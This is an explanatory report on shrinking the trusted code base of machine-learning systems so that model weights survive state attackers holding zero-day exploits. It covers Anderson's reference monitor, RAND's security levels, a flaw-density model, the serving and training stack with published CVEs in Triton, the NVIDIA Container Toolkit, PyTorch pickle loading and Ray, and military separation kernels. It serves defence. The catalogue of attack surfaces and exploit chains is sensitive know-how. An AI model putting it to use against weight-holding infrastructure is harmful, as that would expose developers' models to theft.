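# Shrinking the trusted code base of machine-learning systems to protect model weights from state zero-day exploits

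## What a trusted code base is, and why unknown exploits make its size matter

A machine-learning model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that a computer uses to turn an input into an answer. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's permission. A developer can encrypt weights on disk and on the network, but they must be unencrypted, or plaintext, while the chips compute with them. During that time, a good deal of ordinary software can read them, including the operating system's kernel (the most privileged part, which controls memory and devices) and the driver that controls the GPUs, the processors that do most of the computing.

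The trusted code base of a machine-learning system is all the software whose failure alone could expose the model's weights. "Trusted" means that the weights are safe only if this code works, whether or not anyone has good reason to think it does.

The trusted code base includes only code whose compromise would alone be enough to give an attacker access to the weights. If a web server that receives users' requests runs in its own compartment, an attacker who takes it over still has to get past the kernel to reach the weights, so the kernel is part of the trusted code base and the web server is not. For the same reason, the size of a company's whole codebase is a poor guide to the size of its trusted code base. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, says in a proposal that the codebases of leading AI laboratories contain up to billions of lines, but a billing page with no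 path to the weights is not part of the trusted code base.

### The reference monitor

The idea that security-critical code should be small goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson assumed a malicious user with a legitimate account who writes programs to seize control of the machine. A barrier around the system can't stop someone already inside it, so the defence has to sit in the part of the system that controls how programs run. Anderson called this defence a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do.

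Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism: it must be tamper-proof, it must always be invoked, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The first two depend on the third, because nobody can know whether the mechanism is tamper-proof or whether some path bypasses it without checking it in full.

The study's example was a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But a program had to call on the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. GCOS III as a whole did not qualify as a reference monitor either. With its supporting software, it came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which Anderson judged far too many to check.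 It was also not tamper-proof, since several teams had already broken into it.

Those break-ins raise the question of why the Air Force could not simply hire good attackers and fix whatever they found. Anderson thought little of this. A test team's success depends on who is on it, and fixing the flaws that it finds gives no assurance about the others. Even a team that finds nothing leaves the security of the system unknown. (No such team had yet failed.)

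The Department of Defense (1985) turned these ideas into a standard for rating computer systems, known as the Orange Book for its cover. It standardized the term "trusted computing base", meaning all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a system's security policy. Firmware is the software inside a device such as a GPU, so it is part of the trusted code base too. For its higher ratings, the Orange Book required a trusted computing base small enough to analyze and test thoroughly, and this requirement has outlasted the standard itself. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) already described the standard as an interim stage. Lipner, who had been a member of Anderson's panel four decades earlier, presents its history in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) as a cautionary tale for anyone who wants to mandate better security.

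### Zero-days, chains and stockpiles

An exploit is a working method for taking advantage of a software flaw. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, defines a zero-day as a flaw that neither the software's vendor nor the wider security community has yet found or fixed, so the vendor has had zero days to deal with it. Most of this field's vocabulary comes from that study.

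Patching cannot protect against a zero-day, because somebody has to report a flaw to the vendor before the vendor can write a fix and users can install it. A fully updated machine is therefore as vulnerable to an unreported flaw as one that has missed updates.

A single flaw often gives an attacker only part of the access they need, so an exploit chain combines several. For example, one flaw might let the attacker run code on the machine, and another might let them break out of a confined program into the kernel. RAND's list of known cases includes Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme using at least four zero-days, and Operation Triangulation, which used four to spy on the iPhones of employees at the security company Kaspersky.

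States and their suppliers also keep stockpiles of exploits for later use. The US National Security Agency reportedly found the flaw behind an exploit called EternalBlue years before the flaw became public. A 2017 leak indicated that the CIA held exploits for the main phone and desktop operating systems, as well as routers and web browsers.

A state need not find all of these itself. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's study, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that Chinese regulations require researchers and companies with any presence in the country to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its offensive hackers. A capable attacker can also break into the channels through which researchers report flaws to vendors, and keep receiving new ones. Nevo guessed that China holds dozens or hundreds of zero-days.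 The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed widely about access to zero-days at this scale, so any estimate of a stockpile's size is uncertain.

The number of zero-days an attacker has changes what a defence must do. RAND contrasts an attacker who has two with one who has fifty. Monitoring software and a modest second line of defence may well stop the attacker with two, but the one with fifty can probably spare one to attack the monitoring software.

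Stockpiles also undermine the common practice of measuring security by what a break-in would cost. By that measure, if an exploit for the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, Chrome is safe from anyone unwilling to spend that much. RAND argues that a state's marginal cost, the cost of one more attack, is far lower, because the state has already paid for the exploit and can use it many times. Each further use takes the work of delivering it and carries some risk that the victim notices and the vendor fixes the flaw for everybody. Over twenty operations, a $500,000 exploit costs $25,000 per operation, and a twenty-first operation adds no development cost. Brokers' published prices, which run from $10,000 to $2.5 million, are therefore a poor guide to what an attack costs a state with a stockpile.

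### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class with the same number. The resources in the table are rough upper bounds for a single operation.

| Attacker | People, time and budget | Security level | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | SL1 | No number set |
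| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 | No number set |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | SL3 | Two |
| OC4, standard operations by leading state groups | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | SL4 | Four |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, $1 billion | SL5 | Eight |

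OC4 and OC5 operations differ in priority as much as in skill. The leading states can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers the handful they care about most. RAND also words its top security level more cautiously than the others. It says an SL4 system "can likely" thwart OC4 attackers, but only that one could plausibly claim an SL5 system would thwart OC5 attackers.

RAND first addresses code size at SL3, where it wants any code that touches the weights to offer only simple forms of access and include as little outside software as possible. At SL4, the remaining attack surface must be small enough for people to review and test comprehensively, often by hand, which is close to what Anderson asked for in 1972.

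Independent layers, the last column of the table, are RAND's main answer to stockpiled exploits. An independent layer is a defence that should hold even if every other layer has completely failed, and RAND counts a break in one layer during testing as a failure of the whole system. It asks for eight layers at SL5 because it expects attackers at that level to produce new zero-days rapidly. RAND based the number on consultation with experts, who disagree sharply about what SL5 requires, and not on a calculation.

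In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. IFP likewise finds that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top state. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that builders could use proven technology today to make sites that only run finished models, on minimal purpose-built systems, if operators accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access.

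### A simple model of size

The size of the trusted code base matters so much against a stockpile of exploits because each added line may contain a usable flaw, meaning one that an attacker could turn into a working exploit. Suppose each line independently has a probability d of containing a usable flaw. Then the expected number of usable flaws in L lines is dL, and the probability that there are none is (1 − d)^L, which is about exp(−dL) for small d. The next table assumes one usable flaw per 100,000 lines, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic and not a measurement.

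| Lines of trusted code | Expected usable flaws | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | 100 | Effectively zero |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.00005 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The first cuts improve security very little. Deleting nine-tenths of a ten-million-line system would be a major engineering feat, but it would still leave about ten flaws, and an attacker may need only one. The chance of having no flaws starts to rise noticeably only as L approaches 1/d. Patching looks weak for the same reason, since each patch removes only one flaw out of a hundred.

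Engineers can also lower d by rewriting code in safer languages or proving it correct. To give ten million lines the same 0.90 chance as ten thousand, they would have to cut d by a factor of a thousand, to one flaw per hundred million lines. Deleting code, or moving it to where it cannot reach the weights, lowers L instead.

No attacker knows of every flaw. Suppose a state has found one in twenty. It then expects to know of five in the ten-million-line system, and the chance that it knows of none is exp(−5), or under 1 per cent. For the ten-thousand-line system, the chance that it knows of none is 99.5 per cent.

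The model is crude. Flaw density varies between pieces of code, and it is probably higher than average in the code around model weights. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that machine-learning infrastructure is "shockingly insecure" even by the standards of other software, and that GPU firmware usually isn't audited. If the true density were ten times the assumed one, the chance that ten thousand lines contain no flaw would drop from 0.90 to 0.37. If it were ten times lower, ten million lines would still contain about ten flaws. A tenfold error in d therefore wouldn't change the conclusion that large systems contain flaws, but it could overturn the conclusion that small ones probably don't.

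An attacker must also be able to reach a flaw to exploit it. An operating system may include drivers for devices that a given machine does not have, and a flaw in one of them is harmless if no attacker can make the driver run. Raw line counts include such code and so overstate the danger. L should count only the code that an attacker can send input to, directly or through another program, and that can itself reach the weights. The points where input can arrive make up the attack surface. Mark Dowd, a security researcher quoted by RAND, thinks a persistent attacker can be expected to find a flaw there: "the attack surface is the vulnerability. Finding a bug there is just a detail."

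Eight layers of defence help only if they are separate and small enough that some of them have no usable flaw. The model assumes they are separate. If each layer had its own 100,000 lines, each would contain a usable flaw with probability 0.63, and all eight would with probability 0.63 to the eighth power, or about 2.5 per cent, which is a respectable defence even though each layer is weak. But if all eight run on one kernel of ten million lines, a single flaw in that kernel may compromise every layer. And if each layer has its own ten million lines, every layer almost certainly contains a flaw, and an attacker with fifty zero-days may have one for each.

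### Why weights are an unusual asset

A company cannot revoke stolen weights the way it can revoke a stolen password, and the thief avoids nearly all the cost of making them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) with a finished model. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can retrain the model to remove any refusals the developer built in.

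Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that whether a better model makes a stolen one obsolete depends on the purpose of the theft. A state in economic competition might still end up years ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and a model that can help someone do serious harm keeps that ability after its developer releases a stronger one. The weights therefore have to stay secret for years, during which the attacker can keep looking for flaws.

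Some properties of weights make them easier to defend. Weights are a discrete digital object, as RAND notes in a further report on protecting algorithmic secrets, whereas a training method also exists in documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. It therefore makes sense to guard weights with a small, hardened layer of software. A frontier model's weights also run to terabytes, so they are slow to move. At SL5, RAND would cap the data leaving an isolated network that holds weights at 50 gigabytes a month. A thief who used the whole allowance would need 40 months to remove a two-terabyte model.

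The hard part is protecting the weights while they are in use. The closest precedent is the private key of a root certificate authority, one of the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. Such a key is tiny and can stay permanently inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses the key without revealing it. RAND would like a similar device for weights but knew of none in 2024. Signing a certificate is a short, fixed calculation that one small device can do alone, but a running frontier model sits in plaintext on thousands of chips that exchange data at high speed and answer requests from the internet. The machines that hold those chips typically run the same software, with the same flaws, so an exploit that works on one will probably work on the rest.

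## The machine-learning software stack, layer by layer, and where flaws have been found

A question typed into a chatbot passes through about a dozen pieces of software before a GPU does any arithmetic. Different companies and volunteer projects wrote them, mostly for speed and convenience, and a security failure in almost any of them could expose the plaintext weights.

### One request, from the network to the GPU and back

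The request first reaches a gateway. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, usually places the gateway in a zone at the edge of the data centre, where it filters content, limits how much each user can ask and picks a server to answer. None of this requires the weights, so an operator can keep the gateway out of the trusted code base, provided it shares no machines or passwords with the systems behind it.

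Behind the gateway, orchestration software decides which programs run on which machines and restarts them when hardware fails. Guo and Tomlinson say that Slurm is widespread in clusters built like supercomputers and that Kubernetes is becoming more common in virtualised ones. Many AI teams also use Ray, which spreads a Python program over many machines. An orchestrator doesn't need to read the weights itself, but anyone who controls it can get at them by starting their own program on a machine that holds them.

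On the chosen server, a container runtime has already started the model's software inside a container, a package with its own view of the machine's files and network. Containers on one machine share its kernel, so they isolate programs less strongly than separate machines would. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit needs administrator ("root") rights on the host machine to make the GPU available inside the container.

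The serving engine, the program that loads the weights and answers requests, runs inside the container. Well-known engines include vLLM, SGLang, and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Triton Inference Server. According to vLLM's guide to its engine, a scheduler picks which waiting requests go into the next step of computation, and a cache manager allocates blocks of GPU memory, often hundreds of thousands, to hold intermediate results. Another component splits the work between GPUs when a model is too big for one.

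The engine does its mathematics through PyTorch, the library in which researchers write most models. PyTorch calls NVIDIA's CUDA libraries, which contain tuned routines for operations such as matrix multiplication. Where no ready-made routine exists, a compiler can generate GPU code while the server is running, so the machine often has a compiler installed. All of this software typically runs in a few processes under one user account, so any Python package the engine imports can read the weights, even one that only draws progress bars.

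*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs what happens below that point. A user-mode driver, a library inside the engine's process, turns CUDA calls into commands for the GPU. A kernel driver inside Linux sets up the GPU and manages its memory. On the GPU, a small control processor called the GSP runs firmware that now does much of the kernel driver's former work. The code and data for a computation are in plaintext in GPU memory. The GPU rereads the weights for each new token, so the weights stay there as long as the server is up.

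If the server is a virtual machine, a hypervisor runs underneath Linux and divides the physical machine between guests. The hypervisor can normally read everything in a guest's memory, which GPU confidential computing aims to prevent. The physical machine also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets administrators restart and repair the server remotely. Guo and Tomlinson point out that the BMC works independently of the main operating system and can install firmware and control how the machine starts.

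The answer then comes back up the same path. The engine picks a token from the probabilities the GPU calculated, repeats the step until the answer is complete, and sends the text out through the gateway.

### How large each layer is

The available line counts come from different dates and tools. The best basis for comparing layers is the set of counts that Debian, a Linux distribution, publishes for its packages, because it makes them all in the same way. sk's *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* gives a newer figure for Linux, using four counting tools on a June 2026 test version. OpenNN's *Source lines of code* counts only PyTorch's compiled core, excluding tests, third-party code and Python. OpenNN makes a smaller rival library, so it has a reason to make PyTorch look big, but its count is lower than Debian's.

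The SGLang figure comes from its own developers, in LMSYS's *Mini-SGLang* (2025). The Kubernetes figure, from EnterpriseTech's *Kubernetes Project Showing Signs of Maturity* (2018), is old and includes automatically generated files. For closed software, outsiders can measure only the size of the files. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* gives the size of NVIDIA's GPU firmware, and the Python Package Index, from which most people install PyTorch, shows the size of each download. A dash in the table marks a layer without a dependable count.

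| Layer | What it does | Size, date and method | Source | Route to plaintext weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration (Kubernetes, Ray, Slurm) | Places and restarts programs across the cluster | Kubernetes: nearly 2 million lines, all languages, December 2018 (EnterpriseTech) | Open | Indirect: can start a program where the weights are |
| Container runtime and NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Starts containers and gives them a GPU | — | Open | Yes, through root rights on the host |
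| Serving engine (vLLM, SGLang, Triton, TensorRT-LLM) | Loads the weights and batches requests | SGLang: nearly 300,000 lines of Python, December 2025 (LMSYS) | Mostly open | Yes, directly |
| PyTorch and Python packages | Defines and runs the model's operations | PyTorch 2.9.1, 2025: 1,473,255 lines of Python and 942,030 of C++ (Debian). Core of 2.12.0, including GPU code: 920,576 lines (OpenNN, using the tool cloc) | Open | Yes, from the engine's process |
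| CUDA libraries and compiler | Supplies and generates GPU routines | cuBLAS 594 MB and cuDNN 707 MB, downloads for PyTorch 2.8.0, 2025 | Mostly closed | Yes, from the engine's process and on the GPU |
| User-mode driver | Turns CUDA calls into GPU commands | — | Closed | Yes, from the engine's process |
| Kernel driver | Sets up the GPU and manages its memory | Version 550.163.01, 2025: 1,143,669 lines of C and 22,547 of C++ (Debian) | Open version available | Yes |
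| Linux | Controls memory, devices and isolation | 6.16.9, 2025: 26,562,645 lines of C (Debian). 7.2-rc1, June 2026: about 32.4 million lines of code in all languages (sk) | Open | Yes |
| Hypervisor | Divides a machine between guests | KVM, a common one, is part of the Linux count | Varies | Yes, without confidential computing |
| GPU firmware | Starts the GPU and manages its resources | 62 MB for several GPU generations, by 2024 (Phoronix) | Closed | Yes |
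| Management controller | Remote power, repair and firmware updates | — | Varies | Indirect: controls firmware and start-up |

The line counts in the table add up to more than 30 million, but Linux accounts for most of that, and most of Linux is drivers for hardware that a given server doesn't have. The largest driver, for AMD's graphics chips, has about 6.35 million lines by sk's count, and a server with NVIDIA GPUs doesn't need it.

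Excluding Linux doesn't solve the problem. SGLang, the PyTorch core (as OpenNN counts it) and NVIDIA's kernel driver total about 2.4 million lines. At the illustrative density of one usable flaw per 100,000 lines, they would contain about 24 usable flaws, not counting the closed software. An attacker could not reach all of them, but most would have to be unreachable for the operator to have much chance of facing no reachable flaw.

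Comparing download sizes can exaggerate how much of the stack an operator could cut. *MiniTensor* (2026) reports a 2.6 MB download for its small alternative to PyTorch, compared with 887.9 MB for PyTorch 2.8.0. Part of the difference comes from large GPU components that the alternative leaves out, so the comparison is a poor guide to how small a real server's software could be.

The stack also changes fast. By Debian's counts, PyTorch's Python code grew by 15 per cent and its C++ code by 5 per cent between versions 2.6.0 and 2.9.1, both released in 2025. The Linux source grew by some 563,000 lines, including comments and blanks, between version 7.1 and the first test version of 7.2. Open Hub, which tracks open-source projects, recorded 52,464 changes to Kubernetes by 2,728 people in the year to August 2025, or more than 140 a day. For much of this stack, the complete check that Anderson wanted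 would be out of date within days.

The open-source column also needs a caveat, because NVIDIA's open kernel driver relies on the GSP firmware, which is closed. NVIDIA's documentation says that Blackwell and later GPUs work only with this open driver. A personal blog, threedots.ovh, reports that the main compiled component is 44 MB in the proprietary driver and 6.3 MB in the open one. That gap overstates how much code has moved to the GPU, because the larger file also contains other firmware. Still, much of the driver's work now happens on the GPU, in code that outsiders cannot read. The user-mode driver, which sits above the kernel driver, is closed as well. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that NVIDIA's proprietary components still make security analysis difficult.

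Keeping source code closed is a weaker obstacle for a state, which can try to steal the code. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of the zero-days attackers used in 2025, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) describe a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that targeted technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code. They think the attackers could use such material to find new flaws in the vendors' products.

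### What training adds

Training keeps most of this stack but replaces the serving engine with a framework such as Megatron Core or DeepSpeed, and it gives many more machines access to the weights. A large run may use as many as tens of thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange gradients (the corrections that training applies to the weights) and, in many set-ups, parts of the weights themselves. Collective-communication libraries organise this traffic. To keep it fast, the network cards use remote direct memory access, which copies data between two machines' memory without involving their CPUs. The operating systems therefore do not inspect each transfer, and the cards' drivers and firmware become part of the trusted code base. Guo and Tomlinson note that some developers now train one model across several data centres, so this traffic also crosses long-distance links.

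Hardware failures happen daily and sometimes hourly in the largest data centres, according to Guo and Tomlinson, so a training program frequently saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and whatever else it needs to resume. Each checkpoint copies the weights from the GPU to storage. If the training machine encrypts the weights first and keeps the key, the storage system can stay outside the trusted code base. Otherwise, the trusted code base includes the storage software and its administrators' tools.

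A server that answers text questions takes in only text, whereas training data includes video, audio and PDF files from outside the company. Decoders for such formats are a well-known source of security flaws. Charrier and colleagues describe an attack on Samsung phones in which a single flaw in an image-reading library gave access to the phone's stored pictures and videos, because the library ran with all the rights of the service that used it. PyTorch's standard data loader similarly runs on the training machine, which holds the weights. A developer could instead decode the files on machines that hold no weights and pass on only the results, though this would be less convenient.

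The hardest addition to control is the researchers' own code. RAND's proposal for secure inference sites assumes fixed software, but researchers change training code daily. That code and the packages it imports run in the process that holds the weights. In December 2022 an attacker reached PyTorch users without needing a flaw in PyTorch's code, by uploading a malicious package to the Python Package Index under the name of a PyTorch component, torchtriton. For about five days, people who installed PyTorch's daily test build on Linux could receive it, and it collected private keys and other files from their machines.

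### Flaws in the software around the model

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 security advisories for software built around language models. It found no type of coding weakness unique to language models. The largest group was injection flaws, in which a program runs input that it should have treated as data. Many of the advisories concern applications that never hold a developer's weights, so the number of advisories is a poor measure of the risk to weights. The types of flaw are more informative, because one of the most common, unsafe deserialisation, also occurs in software that does hold weights.

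Deserialisation means rebuilding a program's data from a file or message. Python's usual format for this, pickle, can include instructions to run, so loading a stranger's pickle file can run the stranger's code. PyTorch has long used pickle for model files. It offered a restricted mode meant to load them safely, but in April 2025 its maintainers disclosed that a malicious file could run code even in that mode. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of known flaws as CVE-2025-32434, and PyTorch 2.6 fixed it.

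In November 2025 the security company Oligo reported unsafe uses of pickle in the internal messages of several inference engines, including vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM. Developers had copied the pattern from one project to another. An operator who ran two different engines to avoid a shared flaw might still have had this one in both. Charrier and colleagues observe that deserialisation flaws often let attackers run code reliably without having to corrupt a program's memory, which is difficult.

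Attackers can also exploit a model's output. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), which compiled 116 flaws, cites a 2025 advisory for a flaw in the part of vLLM that turns the output of one coding model, Qwen3-Coder, into calls to other programs. The flaw allowed an attacker to run code on the server. Users influence what a model writes, so the code that interprets its output is part of the attack surface. Each new model format or tool that an engine supports adds more such code. In an account of its testing, vLLM (2026) calls the breadth that makes the engine useful "the exact surface area we have to defend on every commit".

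A chain of three flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334), described by the security company Wiz in August 2025, came closest to the theft of weights. The chain started with an error message that revealed too much about the server's memory, and it let an outsider without an account run code on the server. Wiz listed theft of the model among the consequences, and NVIDIA fixed the flaws. An attacker who could run code there would not have needed a kernel exploit to reach the weights, because the serving engine already has them.

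At the orchestration layer, Ray was built for trusted networks and accepted jobs without authentication (CVE-2023-48022). Its developer, Anyscale, disputed that this was a flaw. In March 2024, Oligo reported that attackers had spent months taking over Ray clusters that operators had left open to the internet. Reducing the amount of code in Ray would not have protected these clusters if it still accepted jobs without authentication.

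### Flaws in containers, drivers and the machine underneath

Two flaws found in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit could let an attacker running code in one container reach model weights in another container on the same machine. Wiz reported the first (CVE-2024-0132) in September 2024. It was a timing error, in which something can change between a program's safety check and the action that follows, and it let a malicious container reach the host's files and from there take over the machine. NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, and the company issued another in February 2025. Wiz reported the second flaw (CVE-2025-23266) in July 2025. The toolkit's set-up code, which ran as root, accepted settings from the container it was setting up, and this also let an attacker take control of the host.

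To exploit either flaw, an attacker must get a container of their choosing onto the machine. Renting a GPU may be enough on a shared cloud, but on a laboratory's private cluster the attacker would first need a stolen account or a tampered container. The toolkit is small compared with PyTorch or Linux, but its flaws were so serious because it has root privileges.

NVIDIA publishes a bulletin of driver flaws about once a quarter. The October 2025 bulletin included a flaw that let the Linux driver keep using memory it had already released (CVE-2025-23280). Quarkslab, the French security company that found the flaw in the open kernel driver, showed that an ordinary program on the machine could use it to read and write the kernel's memory. The January 2026 bulletin listed an arithmetic error in the Linux kernel driver (CVE-2025-33219) and a flaw that a malicious virtual machine could trigger in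 the software that shares a GPU between guests (CVE-2025-33220). According to NVIDIA, such flaws could at worst let an attacker run code and gain extra privileges.

Driver flaws of this kind generally help only someone who can already run a program on the machine. They matter most when the operator keeps the weights away from that program, for example in another container or virtual machine. Anderson's objection to break-in tests also applies to the bulletins, because they don't show how many flaws remain. Some leaks don't require an attacker to take control. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if nothing clears a GPU's memory between jobs, the next customer may be able to read what the previous one left.

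Less is publicly known about flaws in GPU firmware, in part because outsiders cannot read it. The GPU accepts only firmware with a valid signature, but as Gu and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper, a signature cannot guarantee that the firmware has no vulnerabilities. Management controllers have a worse public record. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in widely used controller software from AMI that let an attacker skip the login (CVE-2024-54085), and by June the US government had listed it among the flaws that attackers were using. Attackers have also exploited hypervisors. In March 2025 VMware fixed three flaws, already used in attacks, that together let an attacker break out of a virtual machine.

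### What attacks on phone GPUs say about data centres

Charrier and colleagues provide good evidence that capable attackers use zero-days against GPU drivers, though the GPU flaws they describe are in phones and other consumer devices. One flaw, CVE-2025-27038, was in the user-mode library for Qualcomm's Adreno GPUs. Attackers combined it with a flaw in the Chrome browser and another in Qualcomm's kernel driver. A second, CVE-2025-6558, was in the corresponding library for Mali GPUs, and the exploit chain that used it ended with a flaw in the Linux kernel's timer code. In both cases a web page could reach the GPU library because browsers let pages draw graphics with the GPU.

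These attacks fit a wider pattern. Browsers confine web pages in a sandbox, a restricted area meant to contain an attacker who takes over the page. All the sandbox escapes that Google analysed from 2025 went through the operating system or a device-specific component, rather than a general flaw in the sandbox itself. Years of work on browser security seem to have pushed attackers towards the vendors' code underneath. The same could happen in a data centre if developers hardened their serving engines but not the GPU driver.

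The comparison is limited because the phone flaws were in Qualcomm's and Arm's drivers, so they don show how many flaws NVIDIA's drivers contain. A web page can also send its own sequence of graphics commands, while someone who sends a question to a model chooses only the text, and the operator's software decides which commands go to the GPU. An outsider would therefore normally have to break into the serving engine before attacking the driver. The phone cases are a much closer match for a shared cloud, where customers run their own GPU programs.

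Google's review covers only detected attacks, so it cannot show that attackers have ignored data-centre drivers. Guo and Tomlinson say that AI chips and their firmware and drivers often lack sufficient monitoring, and an attack there could easily go unrecorded.

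## Separation kernels: the military precedent for dividing one machine into partitions

Much of the software on a GPU server can reach the weights only because it shares a kernel, and often a process, with the code that needs them. A separation kernel is a small kernel that removes this sharing by dividing the machine into partitions, each with its own memory and devices. Data can pass between partitions only along channels that the system's designer has listed. British and American military agencies developed the idea so that one computer could safely handle secrets at different classification levels.

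### Rushby's argument

Rushby's *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981) began with a problem in the secure kernels of the 1970s. Those kernels enforced across the whole machine the rule that information must never flow from a higher classification to a lower one, but ordinary programs kept needing to break it. A program that queued print jobs, for example, ran at the highest level because it had to read files of every classification. It then couldn't delete lower-level files after printing them, because the rule barred high-level programs from changing them. Designers exempted such programs from the rule, so security depended on the kernel and every exempt program, and nobody had stated precisely what to prove about the combination.

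Rushby proposed instead to imagine that each function has its own computer, with wires only between computers that must communicate. Each computer then needs only the security properties its job requires, and many need none, because their wiring limits the harm they can do.

The paper's main example is a device that encrypts traffic between a computer and a network. A "red" component handles the computer's unencrypted data, a "black" component handles the network, and data passes from red to black through an encryption unit. Packet headers have to cross unencrypted, so they bypass the unit on a second wire, which faulty or malicious software in the red component could use to leak secrets. The red software is too large to verify, so Rushby put a small "censor" on the bypass. The censor limits how fast secrets could leak by checking that whatever passes looks like a legitimate header. It is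 the only software in the design that needs to be verified, because a large, unverified program can hold a secret as long as every way out of it is narrow and checked.

Separate boxes are expensive, so Rushby proposed a kernel that imitates them on one processor. It succeeds if the shared machine is indistinguishable to each component from a box of its own. The kernel contains no secrecy rules. Those stay in components such as the censor, which need no special privileges.

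Proving that a kernel does this takes two steps. The first is to "cut the wires". In software, two partitions communicate through a shared object X, which one writes and the other reads. Cutting the wire means replacing X with X1 in the first partition and X2 in the second. If the two partitions are now completely isolated, X was the only channel between them.

The second step is to prove the isolation. Let RED(s) be the part of the machine's state s that the red partition can perceive, and BLACK(s) the part that the black partition can. Every operation f that the machine performs for the red partition must satisfy two equations:

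- RED(f(s)) = g(RED(s)), where g is the matching operation on an imaginary machine that belongs to red alone. What red perceives afterwards therefore depends only on what it could perceive before.
- BLACK(f(s)) = BLACK(s), so black perceives no change.

Four more conditions cover input and output devices. One of them, for example, forbids another partition's device to change red's state.

Rushby also described a working kernel of this type, built by Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment for a PDP-11 minicomputer. It took up about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. Each partition had a fixed region of memory and ran until it yielded the processor, so the kernel had no virtual memory or scheduler. It also banned direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads and writes memory without going through the processor. DMA used absolute addresses, which bypassed the memory protection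 separating the partitions.

### Multiple independent levels of security

The NSA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory later adopted the approach under the name multiple independent levels of security (MILS), and according to Aviation Today's *MILS Operating Systems Safety and Security* (2006), it became a requirement on the F-22 and F-35 fighters. MILS splits the security argument in two, as Boettcher, DeLong and colleagues explain in *Component Security Integration*. The policy architecture is a diagram of boxes and one-way arrows, in which the arrows left out often matter most. One half of the argument is about whether a system wired that way would enforce the policy, and the other is about whether the real machine shares its processor and memory without adding any arrows.

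*Multiple independent levels of safety and security* (2005) summarizes the MILS requirements for security checks with the acronym NEAT, which stands for non-bypassable, evaluatable, always invoked and tamper-proof. The last three are Anderson's requirements from 1972; "evaluatable" means that the code is small and simple enough to check. "Non-bypassable" makes explicit that no component can avoid a check by another route, including one at a lower level of the machine.

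The devices that must be trusted are mostly small, such as encryptors and guards, which inspect messages passing from a secret system to a less secret one. One guard, *Turnstile* (2007), ran on a Rockwell Collins processor with a separation kernel in its microcode, the lowest layer of instructions inside the chip. The NSA approved the kernel partly on the basis of a formal proof. Turnstile's designers put the guard function in its own partition, separate from start-up, audit and health monitoring, so that evaluators could analyse it alone.

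### What the US certified

The NSA's *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (2007), which took four years to develop, set out what a separation kernel had to do and how evaluators should test it. *Cyber security robustness of an embedded computing system*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes the "high robustness" grade as suitable against attacks by nation-states, so the profile's intended attacker resembles RAND's OC5.

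A kernel that conforms to the Separation Kernel Protection Profile reads a table of permitted flows when it starts. *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited*, by Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, who wrote the profile, describes how to use the table to identify which programs must be trustworthy. The designer chooses a basic set of flows between partitions that contains no loops, such as flows from less secret to more secret partitions. Any program that can cause a flow outside that set must be trustworthy.

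Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B became the first operating system certified against the profile, in September 2008. The company's CTO said that the F-22 and F-35 programmes had driven the evaluation, which began in 2005 (Schnakenburg, 2009, *An interview with Green Hills Software’s CTO David Kleidermacher*). It cost millions of dollars and took more than three years (McHale, 2008, *Green Hills Software obtains EAL6+ operating system security certification*). The work included a mathematical proof of the security policy and complete test coverage of the functional requirements. NSA specialists with access to the source code also tried to break in.

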